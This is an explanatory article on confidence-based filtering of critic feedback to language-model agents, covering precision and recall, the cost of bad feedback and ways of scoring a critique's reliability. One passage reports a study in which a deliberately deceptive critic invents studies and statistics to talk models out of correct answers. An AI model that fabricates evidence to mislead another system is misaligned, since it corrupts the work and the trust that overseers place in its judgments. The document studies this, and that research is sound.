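# Filtering unreliable critic feedback before it reaches a language-model agent

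## How a critic's feedback reaches an agent, and where a filter sits

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, using tools or acting in an environment, instead of answering once like a chatbot. It acts, observes the result, and acts again until it finishes or its budget runs out. Many agents work with a second model, a critic, which judges the work in progress and may tell the agent what to change. Critics are sometimes wrong. If a critic objects to a sound step, the agent may change it unnecessarily, and because later steps build on earlier ones, a single bad correction can cause a run that was going well to fail.

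One way to handle unreliable feedback is to filter it. The system's builder gives each piece of feedback a confidence score, which estimates how likely the feedback is to be right, and withholds any that scores too low. Whether this helps depends on what the score actually measures and how well the agent responds to correction.

### The agent loop and the critic

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues) treats an agent as a system with a goal that alternates between observing its environment and acting on it. The trajectory is the record of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. Many agents also write out their reasoning between actions, a pattern that *ReAct* (2022) introduced by adding free text to what an agent can produce at each step.

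A household task from *ALFWorld* (2020) shows the loop. *ALFWorld* turns simulated chores into text games, in which the agent issues commands such as "go to desk 1" and gets back a line or two of description. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which the agent must examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. The agent walks to desk 1, finds the lamp and switches it on (actions 1 and 2). It walks to desk 2 and finds the clock (action 3). Then it tries to examine the clock with the lamp, which is still on the other desk, and the game returns "Nothing happens" (action 4). It goes back to desk 1, fails to pick up the lamp, and switches the lamp on again (actions 5 to 7). It should have picked up the clock and carried it to the lamp.

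In symbols, let $s_t$ be the task and the trajectory up to step $t$. The model picks an action $a_t$ given $s_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the system appends both:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Nothing ever leaves $s$, so a mistake stays in front of the model and colours every later choice.

The critic's feedback also reaches the agent as text. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) give the critic the task, the actions so far, the current observation and the commands the game currently allows. They prompt it for a short analysis and advice for the next steps, and forbid it to issue commands or plan out the whole solution. The system appends the feedback $f_t$ as a message, so the agent chooses its next action based on $s_t \oplus f_t$ instead of $s_t$ alone. The agent's parameters do not change.

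Systems differ in when they call the critic. In Li and colleagues' system, the critic examines each new action, though in household tasks it starts only after the agent has worked alone for an initial stretch. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), which pairs critics with coding agents, the critic reads the trajectory every five or ten steps. Polezhaev and colleagues let the agent decide when to call the critic, up to three times per run.

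The choice of critic strongly affects how often an agent succeeds. Polezhaev and colleagues tested one small model as the agent on ALFWorld. It succeeded 23.8% of the time with no critic, 30.2% with a much larger model as critic, and 49.7% with a small critic they had trained for the job. With the same small critic without that training, success was 20.2%. That is lower than with no critic, but the standard errors are about three points, so the drop is hard to tell from noise.

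### A score, a verdict, a written critique

Feedback is whatever the critic produces for the agent, and it can take different forms for the same step. For action 4, the attempt to examine the clock from the wrong desk, a score would be a number, say 0.1 for the chance that the step helps, and a verdict would be a single word, "incorrect". A critic that gives only scores or verdicts is a verifier. In its written critique, the critic in Li and colleagues' run located the error at action 4, explained that the lamp was no use while the clock was on desk 2, and advised the agent to take the clock to desk 1.

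A bare score does not help an agent much by itself. As Polezhaev and colleagues point out, turning scores into a better action takes a further procedure that generates several candidates and picks among them. A verdict at least tells the agent to try something else. Only the critique bears directly on what to try. The forms also combine: in Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, a reviewing model marks every step of a finished run as correct or incorrect, and adds a critique and a corrected action only where the mark is "incorrect". (They use these reviews as training data, not as live feedback.)

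*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026), a study of how well models revise failed answers, compares a pass/fail verdict, a model's critique, and the checker's raw output: error traces, failed tests, and missed rubric items. It finds that the value of the richer signals varies with the benchmark and the model using them. Raw output from a program has the advantage that a failed test is a fact about the code rather than an opinion. But raw output can also contain too little information, as when the agent read "Nothing happens" and then went to pick up the lamp.

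A critique is more useful than a verdict, but it can be wrong in more ways because a verdict contains only one claim. A critique can correctly report an error but attribute it to the wrong step and suggest a fix that makes matters worse.

### Four outcomes, and how to count them

A complaint is feedback that something is wrong. Each step is either right or mistaken, and the agent either receives a complaint about it or doesn't, so there are four cases. A right complaint is about a real mistake, as the critique of action 4 was. A false alarm is a complaint about work that was right. A missed error is a real mistake about which the agent receives no complaint. Correct silence is the absence of a complaint about work that was right, as when the critic made no complaint about the walks to desk 1 and desk 2.

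Real feedback can be hard to sort into these categories. Li and colleagues describe another run, from a simulated web shop, in which a customer wants a queen-size, redwood-coloured bedspread set for under 60 dollars. The agent saw no redwood in the search results and reasoned that it should widen the search. The critic flagged this thought as an error and told the agent either to open one of the products and check its colour or to change the search. Li and colleagues class the resulting rollback as redundant. That seems fair, but the complaint had some basis, since a colour can be an option that appears only on the product's own page. Exploration in general raises the same difficulty. Opening six drawers in search of a clock looks unproductive but may be what the task requires.

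Suppose a critic reviews 100 steps, 20 of which contain a real mistake. It complains about 25 steps, and 15 of those complaints are correct while the other 10 are false alarms. It therefore misses five mistakes and correctly makes no complaint about 70 steps. The standard measures are precision, the share of complaints delivered to the agent that are correct, and recall, the share of real mistakes for which the agent gets a correct complaint. Here precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

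Real counts are available when the faulty runs are known. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk, took 100 runs that a script had carried out correctly, and made 300 more with one inserted fault each. Verifiers then had to identify the faulty runs. Precision in the table is calculated from the counts, and the last column shows what it would be if only 5% of runs were faulty.

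| Verifier | Faulty runs flagged (of 300) | Clean runs flagged (of 100) | Precision here | Precision at 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, reads only the request and the final reply | 184 | 33 | 85% | 9% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 257 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 297 | 100 | 75% | 5% |

The third verifier has the highest recall, 99%, but is useless because it flags nearly every run, so its precision is close to the share of runs that are faulty. The last column matters most in practice, because most steps of a competent agent are fine and false alarms can then outnumber correct complaints. The perfect precision in the middle row is based on only 100 clean runs. Mohammadi calculates that it would fall to 55% if the false-alarm rate were 3.6%, the upper end of the margin of error.

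Recall can also overstate how well a critic detects faults. Two hundred of the inserted faults left the final reply unchanged, so the verifier that read only the reply saw the same text as in the clean version of the run. It still flagged many of them, because it flagged many clean runs too. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faults. This reduces the reply-only verifier's 61% recall to a difference of 16 percentage points, compared with 83 points for the same model checking every step. Requiring a correct complaint to also name the step where the fault lies lowers the step-checking verifier's recall from 86% to 72%.

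### The filter

The filter stands between the critic and the agent. Write $c(f)$ for the confidence score of a piece of feedback $f$, and $\theta$ for the threshold. The agent then chooses its next action from

$$\tilde{s}_t = \begin{cases} s_t \oplus f_t & \text{if } c(f_t) \ge \theta \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Li and colleagues' system, a complaint from the critic gives the agent text to read and also triggers a rollback, in which the system resets the environment and replays the earlier actions up to the point just before the mistake. The filter stops feedback below the threshold from reaching the agent or causing a rollback, so the agent carries on as if the critic had not complained. Carrying on is the simplest fallback, which is what the agent does when the filter withholds feedback.

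In both *Steer, Don't Solve* and the system of Polezhaev and colleagues, the critic's input includes its own earlier feedback. Anyone who adds a filter has to decide whether withheld feedback stays in that history. If it does, the critic may respond as if the agent had ignored advice it never received.

Suppose a filter lets through 14 of the invented critic's 25 complaints, of which 12 are right and two are false alarms.

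| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right complaints delivered | 15 | 12 |
| False alarms delivered | 10 | 2 |
| Missed errors | 5 | 8 |
| Correct silence | 70 | 78 |
| Precision | 60% | 86% |
| Recall | 75% | 60% |
| Coverage | 100% | 56% |

Coverage is the share of all feedback that passes the filter, here 14 of 25. This critic produces text only when it has a complaint, but if it also sent approvals, they would count too. The filter blocked eight false alarms, but it also blocked three correct complaints, each of which became a missed error.

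Precision rose only because the score tended to be higher for correct complaints than for false alarms. A filter that dropped half the complaints at random would leave precision at about 60% and halve recall, which is strictly worse than no filter. However good the score, no threshold can raise recall above the critic's original 75%, because a filter can only remove complaints and cannot add any about the five mistakes the critic missed.

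For many critics, those missed mistakes are the larger problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges in live transaction systems, cites work by Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude detected real errors in model responses with very low recall, far below that of humans. Mohammadi's best verifier also missed most wordings of one type of fault, an invented promise in the reply to the customer. It caught one of the four wordings every time, but the other three only once in 42 faults.

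### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

Systems with critics often apply a threshold to the quality of the agent's work and ask for another try if the critic predicts that the work will probably fail. For example, users of OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, can set its experimental critic to prompt the agent to revise whenever predicted success falls below a threshold, which is 60% by default. A filter instead applies a threshold to the reliability of the feedback and ignores the critic when it is probably wrong.

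Researchers use "confidence" both for a score on the agent's work and for a score on the critic's feedback. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the work, defining confidence as the estimated probability that the agent's next action will advance the task. A low value is therefore a reason for the critic to complain. Someone who mistook it for a score on the feedback and discarded everything below 0.5 would throw out the complaints about the worst steps.

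With a written critique, the critic's rating of a step and its confidence in that rating can vary independently. If the critic rates a step as bad but is unsure, the first threshold triggers a complaint and the second blocks it.

A quality threshold and a reliability filter are equivalent when the critic outputs only a probability of failure, $p$. Such a critic can only warn that the agent is going to fail, and if its probabilities are accurate, that warning is right with probability $p$. So $c(f) = p$, and a single cut-off decides both whether there is a problem to report and whether the warning is reliable enough to deliver. For example, a rule that asks for a retry whenever predicted success is below 60% delivers every warning with more than a 40% chance of being right, which is a rather permissive filter. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic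 of this type and intervenes when $p$ exceeds 0.6, either by undoing the agent's last action, restoring the environment and letting the agent try again, or by letting the action stand and adding a warning message.

The single number serves both purposes only if the feedback makes no further claim. Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic on whether whole runs succeeded, so $p$ is a forecast about the run. Undoing the last action treats $p$ as a judgement on that action, which may have been sound. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between how likely a run is to fail and whether stepping in now would change the outcome. When the feedback includes advice, $p$ is an even poorer measure of whether the feedback is right. A critic could be 95% sure, correctly, that the alarm-clock run was failing and still tell the agent to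 carry the lamp to desk 2, which the game does not allow.

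## What bad feedback costs an agent compared with no feedback

A filter can only withhold feedback. If the agent then continues without any, the harm the filter can prevent is the difference between the agent's scores with bad feedback and with no feedback. The difference between its scores with good and bad feedback is usually larger. Suppose an agent scores 80 with good feedback, 50 with bad feedback and 50 with none. Its score is 30 points lower with bad feedback than with good, but filtering out all the bad feedback would not raise it.

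### The same loop with faithful, misleading or absent evidence

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions for an agent that searches a small Wikipedia-like collection and has eight steps to reach an answer. Searches return the requested evidence, off-target paragraphs, or nothing about the task. Only this returned text changes between conditions, while the prompt, available actions and decoding settings stay fixed. With no evidence, the agent has to rely on what the model learned in training.

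The two tasks were HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and the F1 score measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a claim is true according to the evidence, and the score is accuracy. The last two columns of the table are differences calculated from the published scores.

| Task and model | Faithful | None | Misleading | Gain from withholding misleading evidence | Loss from withholding faithful evidence |
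|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 30.7 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 17.6 | 22.5 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 36.2 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 49.9 | 13.1 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 56.1 | 17.1 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39.4 | 25.7 |

Misleading evidence is worse than none in every row. GPT-4o, the strongest model here, loses the most on HotpotQA because it could have answered many of the questions from memory. Its figures come from only 100 questions, but a 50-point gap is far too large to be noise.

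False beliefs alone may not explain the low scores in the misleading condition, since random guessing among FEVER's few labels would score above 3%. When the HotpotQA evidence was misleading, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, apparently because it kept searching for a page that the environment would never return. Part of the drop in scores probably comes from agents that never settled on an answer.

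Two further conditions, both with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, test how severe the corruption has to be. When searches returned only pages that were on topic but lacked the supporting facts, F1 was 9.5, still less than half the no-evidence score. When only the first search returned bad evidence and later ones worked normally, F1 recovered to 39.1, close to the 44.8 with faithful evidence throughout. This suggests that most of the harm comes from bad evidence that persists across searches. However, the paper also reports a test in which corrupting only the first result accounted for a large share of the damage to Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with that recovery.

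The ordering stayed the same under other changes to the set-up. A better search tool raised Qwen's score with faithful evidence to 54.9 and left its scores in the other two conditions almost unchanged. On school arithmetic problems, Qwen solved 83% with a working calculator, 52% without the calculator's results, and 14% when those results were off by about a tenth.

### Why a filter depends on the fallback

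Zhang, Wan and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first, warning the agent in its prompt that tool results may be unreliable, raised F1 by 1.4 to 5.7 points, depending on the model and the amount of corruption. The second was a filter, for which the environment drew two results independently for each search and compared their words. If the shared words made up at least half of all the distinct words in the two results, the agent received the evidence. Otherwise it received a message that the search had found nothing.

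| Corruption rate | Change in F1, Qwen2.5-7B | Change in F1, Llama-3.1-8B | Share of results passed, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 | 51% |
| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 | 23% |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 | 8% |

The filter blocked every corrupted result in the Qwen runs, but the gains were small. With Llama, the filter made performance worse.

Much of the difference between the models comes from how many of these questions each can answer without evidence. Llama can answer so few that it scores about as low after an empty search (2.9) as after a misleading one (0.1). It therefore gains almost nothing when the filter blocks bad evidence, and loses a great deal when the filter blocks good evidence by mistake. Qwen can answer more of the questions unaided. The subtractions in the earlier table use runs where the evidence was all good or all bad, so they only indicate the direction of the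 effect in mixed runs.

The filter also seems to have blocked a lot of good evidence. The shares it passed are close to 49%, 25% and 9%, the squares of the shares of clean results, as one would expect if evidence passed only when both draws were clean. If so, the filter discarded roughly 30% of the clean evidence at the lowest corruption rate and 70% at the highest. Zhang, Wan and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the weak fallback. The fallback surely contributed, but a filter with perfect precision and such poor recall would produce disappointing results even with a better fallback.

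They also checked the role of the fallback within a single model. On the 60 questions that Qwen answered correctly with no evidence, the filter improved results by 11.7, 26.7 and 50.0 points as corruption rose. On the other 240, it lowered them by 2.5, 2.9 and 5.4 points. Some of this contrast comes from how the 60 questions were chosen, because at 70% corruption the filter blocks nearly everything and almost recreates the no-evidence condition used to choose them. Sorting the questions by a separate closed-book test reduces the contrast at 70% corruption to a gain of 27.4 points and a loss of 1.3. The losses on hard questions were mostly within the noise, and the overall result missed the researchers' preset significance threshold.

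The agent's own doubts may not replace a filter. In Qwen's runs, more hedging language in the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery, and the agent could sound unsure of the evidence and still follow it.

### From tool results to critiques

*Don't Blindly Trust It* studies tool results, not critiques, so its numbers do not apply directly here. A misleading search result replaces the right page, so the agent loses evidence and is also distracted. But a critic's false alarm is added to the agent's real observations. In the alarm-clock task, an agent with bad advice can still read what is on the desk. An agent without a critic also keeps its tools, so its fallback is much stronger than answering from memory. Both differences suggest that a bad critique should usually do less harm than a corrupted search.

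A critique judges the agent's own work and often tells it what to do, and models tend to comply. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* with a critic that objected to every answer, right or wrong. The prompt told the model to revise only when warranted. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 96.5% to 76.0% when the critic gave a stock phrase of disapproval without any argument. It fell to 54.6% when the critic invented studies and statistics to support its objection.

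Models trained to reason step by step lost far less accuracy. The invented evidence lowered o4-mini's accuracy only from 97.6% to 95.4%. A stronger critic did more harm. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 95.3% to 68.0% under its own critiques and to 60.4% under GPT-4.1's. These models are from early 2025, and the critic was designed to object to everything, so the results show how much harm is possible rather than how much a typical critic does.

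*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most closely matched comparison for a critic that is trying to help. It compares a random search over machine-learning pipelines with a search in which a language model reviewed the scores so far and steered the next choice. With Llama-3.1-8B as critic and eight rounds of search, the guided search ended with a worse pipeline than the random search on seven of eight datasets. In the worst case it lost 0.245 AUC, a measure of classification quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perfect guidance could have gained less than 0.01. The loss mostly disappeared in a larger and longer search, and was much smaller with stronger critics. A single model call produced both the critique and the next choice, so the experiment cannot separate bad advice from bad use of it.

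Du and colleagues also planted errors to see which kinds matter. Random wrong choices did little harm because the search always keeps the best pipeline it has found, but errors that repeatedly steered the search away from good pipelines were damaging. They then added a gate that returned to random choice whenever the latest pipeline failed to improve on the best so far. With the gate, the average result across six datasets rose from 0.0054 AUC below random search to 0.0005 above it, so the gate removed the loss but gave almost no improvement over random search.

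Other critics improve results. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave seven coding models a separate critic that could run its own checks on the finished work. Across four versions of this review, average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. Accuracy fell below the no-review baseline in only five of the 56 combinations of model, benchmark and review design. In one case, an agent's pattern for reading log files had passed the agent's own tests, but the critic found an input on which it failed. Asking the agents to recheck their own finished work gave less consistent results, with average changes from −0.5 to +6.2 points. Despite the average gains from a separate critic, even an accurate critic can disrupt runs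 that were going well.

### Wrong complaints accepted and right ones ignored

Before critics for agents became common, researchers had found that models abandon right answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers and try again with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

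Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same commonsense questions rose to 89.7%. The method filters out every false alarm, because the model never has to reconsider a correct answer.

Later results are more mixed. Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models often repaired them before finishing the answer (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, 2025). Zhang compared first and revised answers for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations (*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, 2026).

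Starting accuracy explains some of this variation. On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But its accuracy fell by 1.1 points, because about 89% of its first answers were right, which left few errors to correct.

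The same study tested classifiers that use the first answer to decide whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% when the classifier decided. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal reasoning task, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% when the classifier decided. These figures are exploratory because the records do not show that the classifiers' test data were independent of the data used to tune them.

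External criticism can also make models abandon right answers. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), chemistry models that were told every answer was wrong, whether or not it was, abandoned 22–32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) suggests that the harm comes from telling models they were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned no right answers when they received a critique of their reasoning without first being told that they had been wrong. However, this was tested on only 20 right answers per model, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%.

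Models also ignore correct feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, with critiques from a model that could see the correct answer. Accuracy still levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15–25% short of that level. Yen and colleagues examined 842 revisions and found that 22% satisfied none of the feedback and 44% satisfied all of it. Some revisions that satisfied all the feedback still failed because they broke something that had worked before.

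Small tool-using agents can repeat a mistake they have just been shown. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents repeated a failed tool call exactly in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, not from the error message, so removing only the message would not have helped much.

Withholding a complaint does no harm if the agent would have ignored it, but agents often do act on useful feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without a user's feedback. On naturalistic data, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more, so it would also lose more if the feedback were withheld.

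An agent that readily accepts correct critiques can also be more easily misled by wrong ones. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising several models on competition mathematics. In one, a reviewer sends advice to a solver, which is free to keep its answer. In the other, three models discuss a shared answer and all must approve it. Correct critiques changed the answer 33.6% of the time with the separate reviewer and 93.5% of the time in the discussion. When the critique was a false alarm, the correct answer was kept 92% of the time with the separate reviewer and 71% of the time in the discussion.

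The discussion still solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%), even though its complaints were less precise. A filter would have more false alarms to stop in the discussion than in the reviewer design, but discarding a correct complaint would also do more harm, because the models would probably have acted on it.

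## Where confidence scores come from and what they measure

Every confidence score reflects how likely something is, but not necessarily the thing that matters to the agent. For a written critique, a score might reflect the probability that the critic would produce that wording, that its verdict on the work is correct, or that its advice would help the agent finish the task. For example, a critique of the alarm-clock run could rightly fault action 4 but advise carrying the lamp to desk 2. Its wording would be fluent and its verdict correct, but the agent couldn't follow its advice.

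### Token probabilities across the whole critique

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The simplest confidence score is the average probability of the tokens it picked. For a critique with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, written after an input $X$ that contains the task and the trajectory, the score is

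$$c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)$$

Li and colleagues use this score in their filter. Its main weakness is that the mean can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose a critic writes 20 tokens that send the agent to fetch the wrong object. The token that names the object has probability 0.30, and the other 19 each have 0.99. The mean is about 0.96, so the critique passes a threshold of 0.93. The same filter would discard a correct critique of five tokens, each with probability 0.90, because its mean is 0.90.

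| How the score combines token probabilities | Wrong 20-token critique | Right five-token critique |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.59 |

The mean fails because the 19 routine tokens outweigh the one that matters. With these probabilities, a critique of 12 or more tokens passes despite one token at 0.30, and a critique of 100 tokens passes despite eight such tokens. The geometric mean, which is the inverse of perplexity, is only slightly stricter and still passes the wrong critique. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly this text, but it shrinks with length, so a 100-token critique with every token at 0.99 scores only 0.37.

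The minimum gets this example right, but a token can have a low probability simply because several words would do equally well, such as "lamp" and "light". A critic that is wrong about the object may also give the wrong name a probability of 0.99, in which case none of the four scores would reveal the error.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), which compares 27 ways of estimating confidence, describes two partial remedies. One gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The other splits the text into claims and scores each claim from its own tokens. For a critique, that could mean separate scores for the verdict, the step it blames and the fix it proposes. This would keep the rest of the critique from diluting a claim's score, but each score would still reflect how likely the critic was to generate the claim's wording.

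Entropy takes into account the tokens the model could have picked as well as the one it did. It is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability widely. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, turn it into a confidence score for each position $t$ and average over the feedback:

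$$c_t = 1 - \frac{H(P_t)}{\log |\mathcal{V}|}, \qquad H(P_t) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. Dividing by $\log|\mathcal{V}|$ keeps the score between 0 and 1, but it also pushes most scores close to 1. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a position where the model is split evenly among three words still scores 0.91. Averaging over positions then makes such drops even smaller, so a useful threshold would have to be very close to 1.

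### The probability of the verdict

A score can also come from the one token that carries the verdict. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *VerifiAgent*, built a verifier that first checks whether a solution is complete and consistent, and then checks it again with tools such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. It ends with the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". If $\ell(t)$ is the log probability of that word and $t_1, \dots, t_5$ are the five likeliest tokens at the same position, the confidence score is

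$$V_{\text{score}} = \frac{\exp(\ell(t))}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}\exp(\ell(t_k))}$$

Exponentiating a log probability gives the probability, so the score is the verdict's probability divided by the total probability of the top five tokens. If the verdict "Incorrect" has probability 0.80, "Correct" has 0.15 and the other three tokens total 0.03, the score is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

Spelling can distort this number. *CLSGen* (2026) notes that scores of this type are sensitive to how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose the 0.80 is split between "Incorrect" with 0.50 and "incorrect" with 0.30. The score drops to about 0.51, although the two variants still total 0.80. Adding up the variants of each verdict fixes this.

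When VerifiAgent rejects a solution, it also gives a reason and suggests a revision. $V_{\text{score}}$ covers neither, so a filter that used it would deliver or withhold advice that had not been scored.

Even for the verdict alone, the token's probability can be uninformative. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied judges that analyse a claim against a source document and then give a yes-or-no verdict. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the verdict token had a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. One likely reason is that the judge's written reasoning has already largely settled the verdict. A high probability would then show only that the verdict follows from the reasoning, which may itself be unsound.

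A filter needs a score that ranks correct feedback above incorrect feedback. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means incorrect items tend to score higher. On three public fact-checking benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probability had AUCs of 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. For three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, the AUC was between 0.33 and 0.49.

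In the same study, Qi and colleagues got better results on seven in-house checks of generated text at the job site Indeed, where they work. The verdict probability had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.995 on these checks, so the score can work, but its quality on one task is a poor guide to its quality on another.

The system can also get a confidence score by asking the critic a second question. In a method known as P(True), the system shows a model the original question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses this method to score answers. The same method could score a critique, and the wording of the question would then determine what the probability measures. "Is this complaint correct?" and "Would this advice help?" should get different answers for the lamp critique.

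### Stated numbers and repeated samples

The builder can also ask the critic to state its confidence as a number. One prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* has the model rate its confidence that an answer is correct from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), and the system divides the reply by 100. This scale is ambiguous because someone who is completely unsure about a yes-or-no question should put the chance at 50%, but the prompt puts it at 0. A better scale would run from certainly wrong to certainly right.

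A model can be prompted for its confidence in any event the builder can describe, including that a correction will help. But the resulting scores tend to be high whatever the question. Qi and colleagues found AUCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for stated confidence on four of Indeed's checks. Lin and colleagues tested four models in agent runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

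If token probabilities are available, they can make a stated number less coarse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence as a digit $d$ from 0 to 9, and takes the average over all ten digits instead of the one the model wrote:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 means 0.95. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 7 and 0.1 to 2, it will usually write 9, but the score is the weighted average, 0.82.

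Another approach is to run the critic several times with some randomness and count how often it reaches the same verdict. With $N$ runs, the score for a verdict $v$ is

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_j = v]$$

With written critiques, the builder also has to decide what counts as agreement. Suppose eight of ten critiques call the alarm-clock run faulty, but five blame action 4 and three blame action 6. Agreement is 0.8 on the verdict but only 0.5 on the most common location, and it might be even lower on the fix. One solution is to group the samples by meaning before counting, as the semantic entropy method does.

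Agreement measures how consistently the critic gives the same judgment across samples. It is evidence of correctness when the critic's errors are random, because random errors seldom coincide. If the critic has a systematic misconception, taking more samples will just repeat the same error.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to predict whatever its training labels record, so its builder decides what it predicts by choosing the labels. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple linear model that reads the judge's internal activations at the last token and predicts whether the verdict is right. The training data came from a collection of about 23,000 comparisons in which a judge had to pick the better of two answers.

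They compared the probe with stated confidence and with agreement among ten samples. The table shows calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. Lower is better. The benchmark in the first column uses the same type of data as the probe's training set, while the other two benchmarks were new to the probe.

| Score | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
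|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was the most accurate on the two harder benchmarks but the least accurate on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to judges usually being right on RewardBench, so high confidence happens to match their accuracy and the more cautious probe's confidence scores are too low. The ranking also depended on the judge. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge on human preferences, agreement among samples (0.065) did slightly better than the probe (0.077).

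A low calibration error does not guarantee a useful filter. A critic that is right 80% of the time could give every critique a score of 0.8 and have no calibration error, but no threshold could separate its right critiques from its wrong ones.

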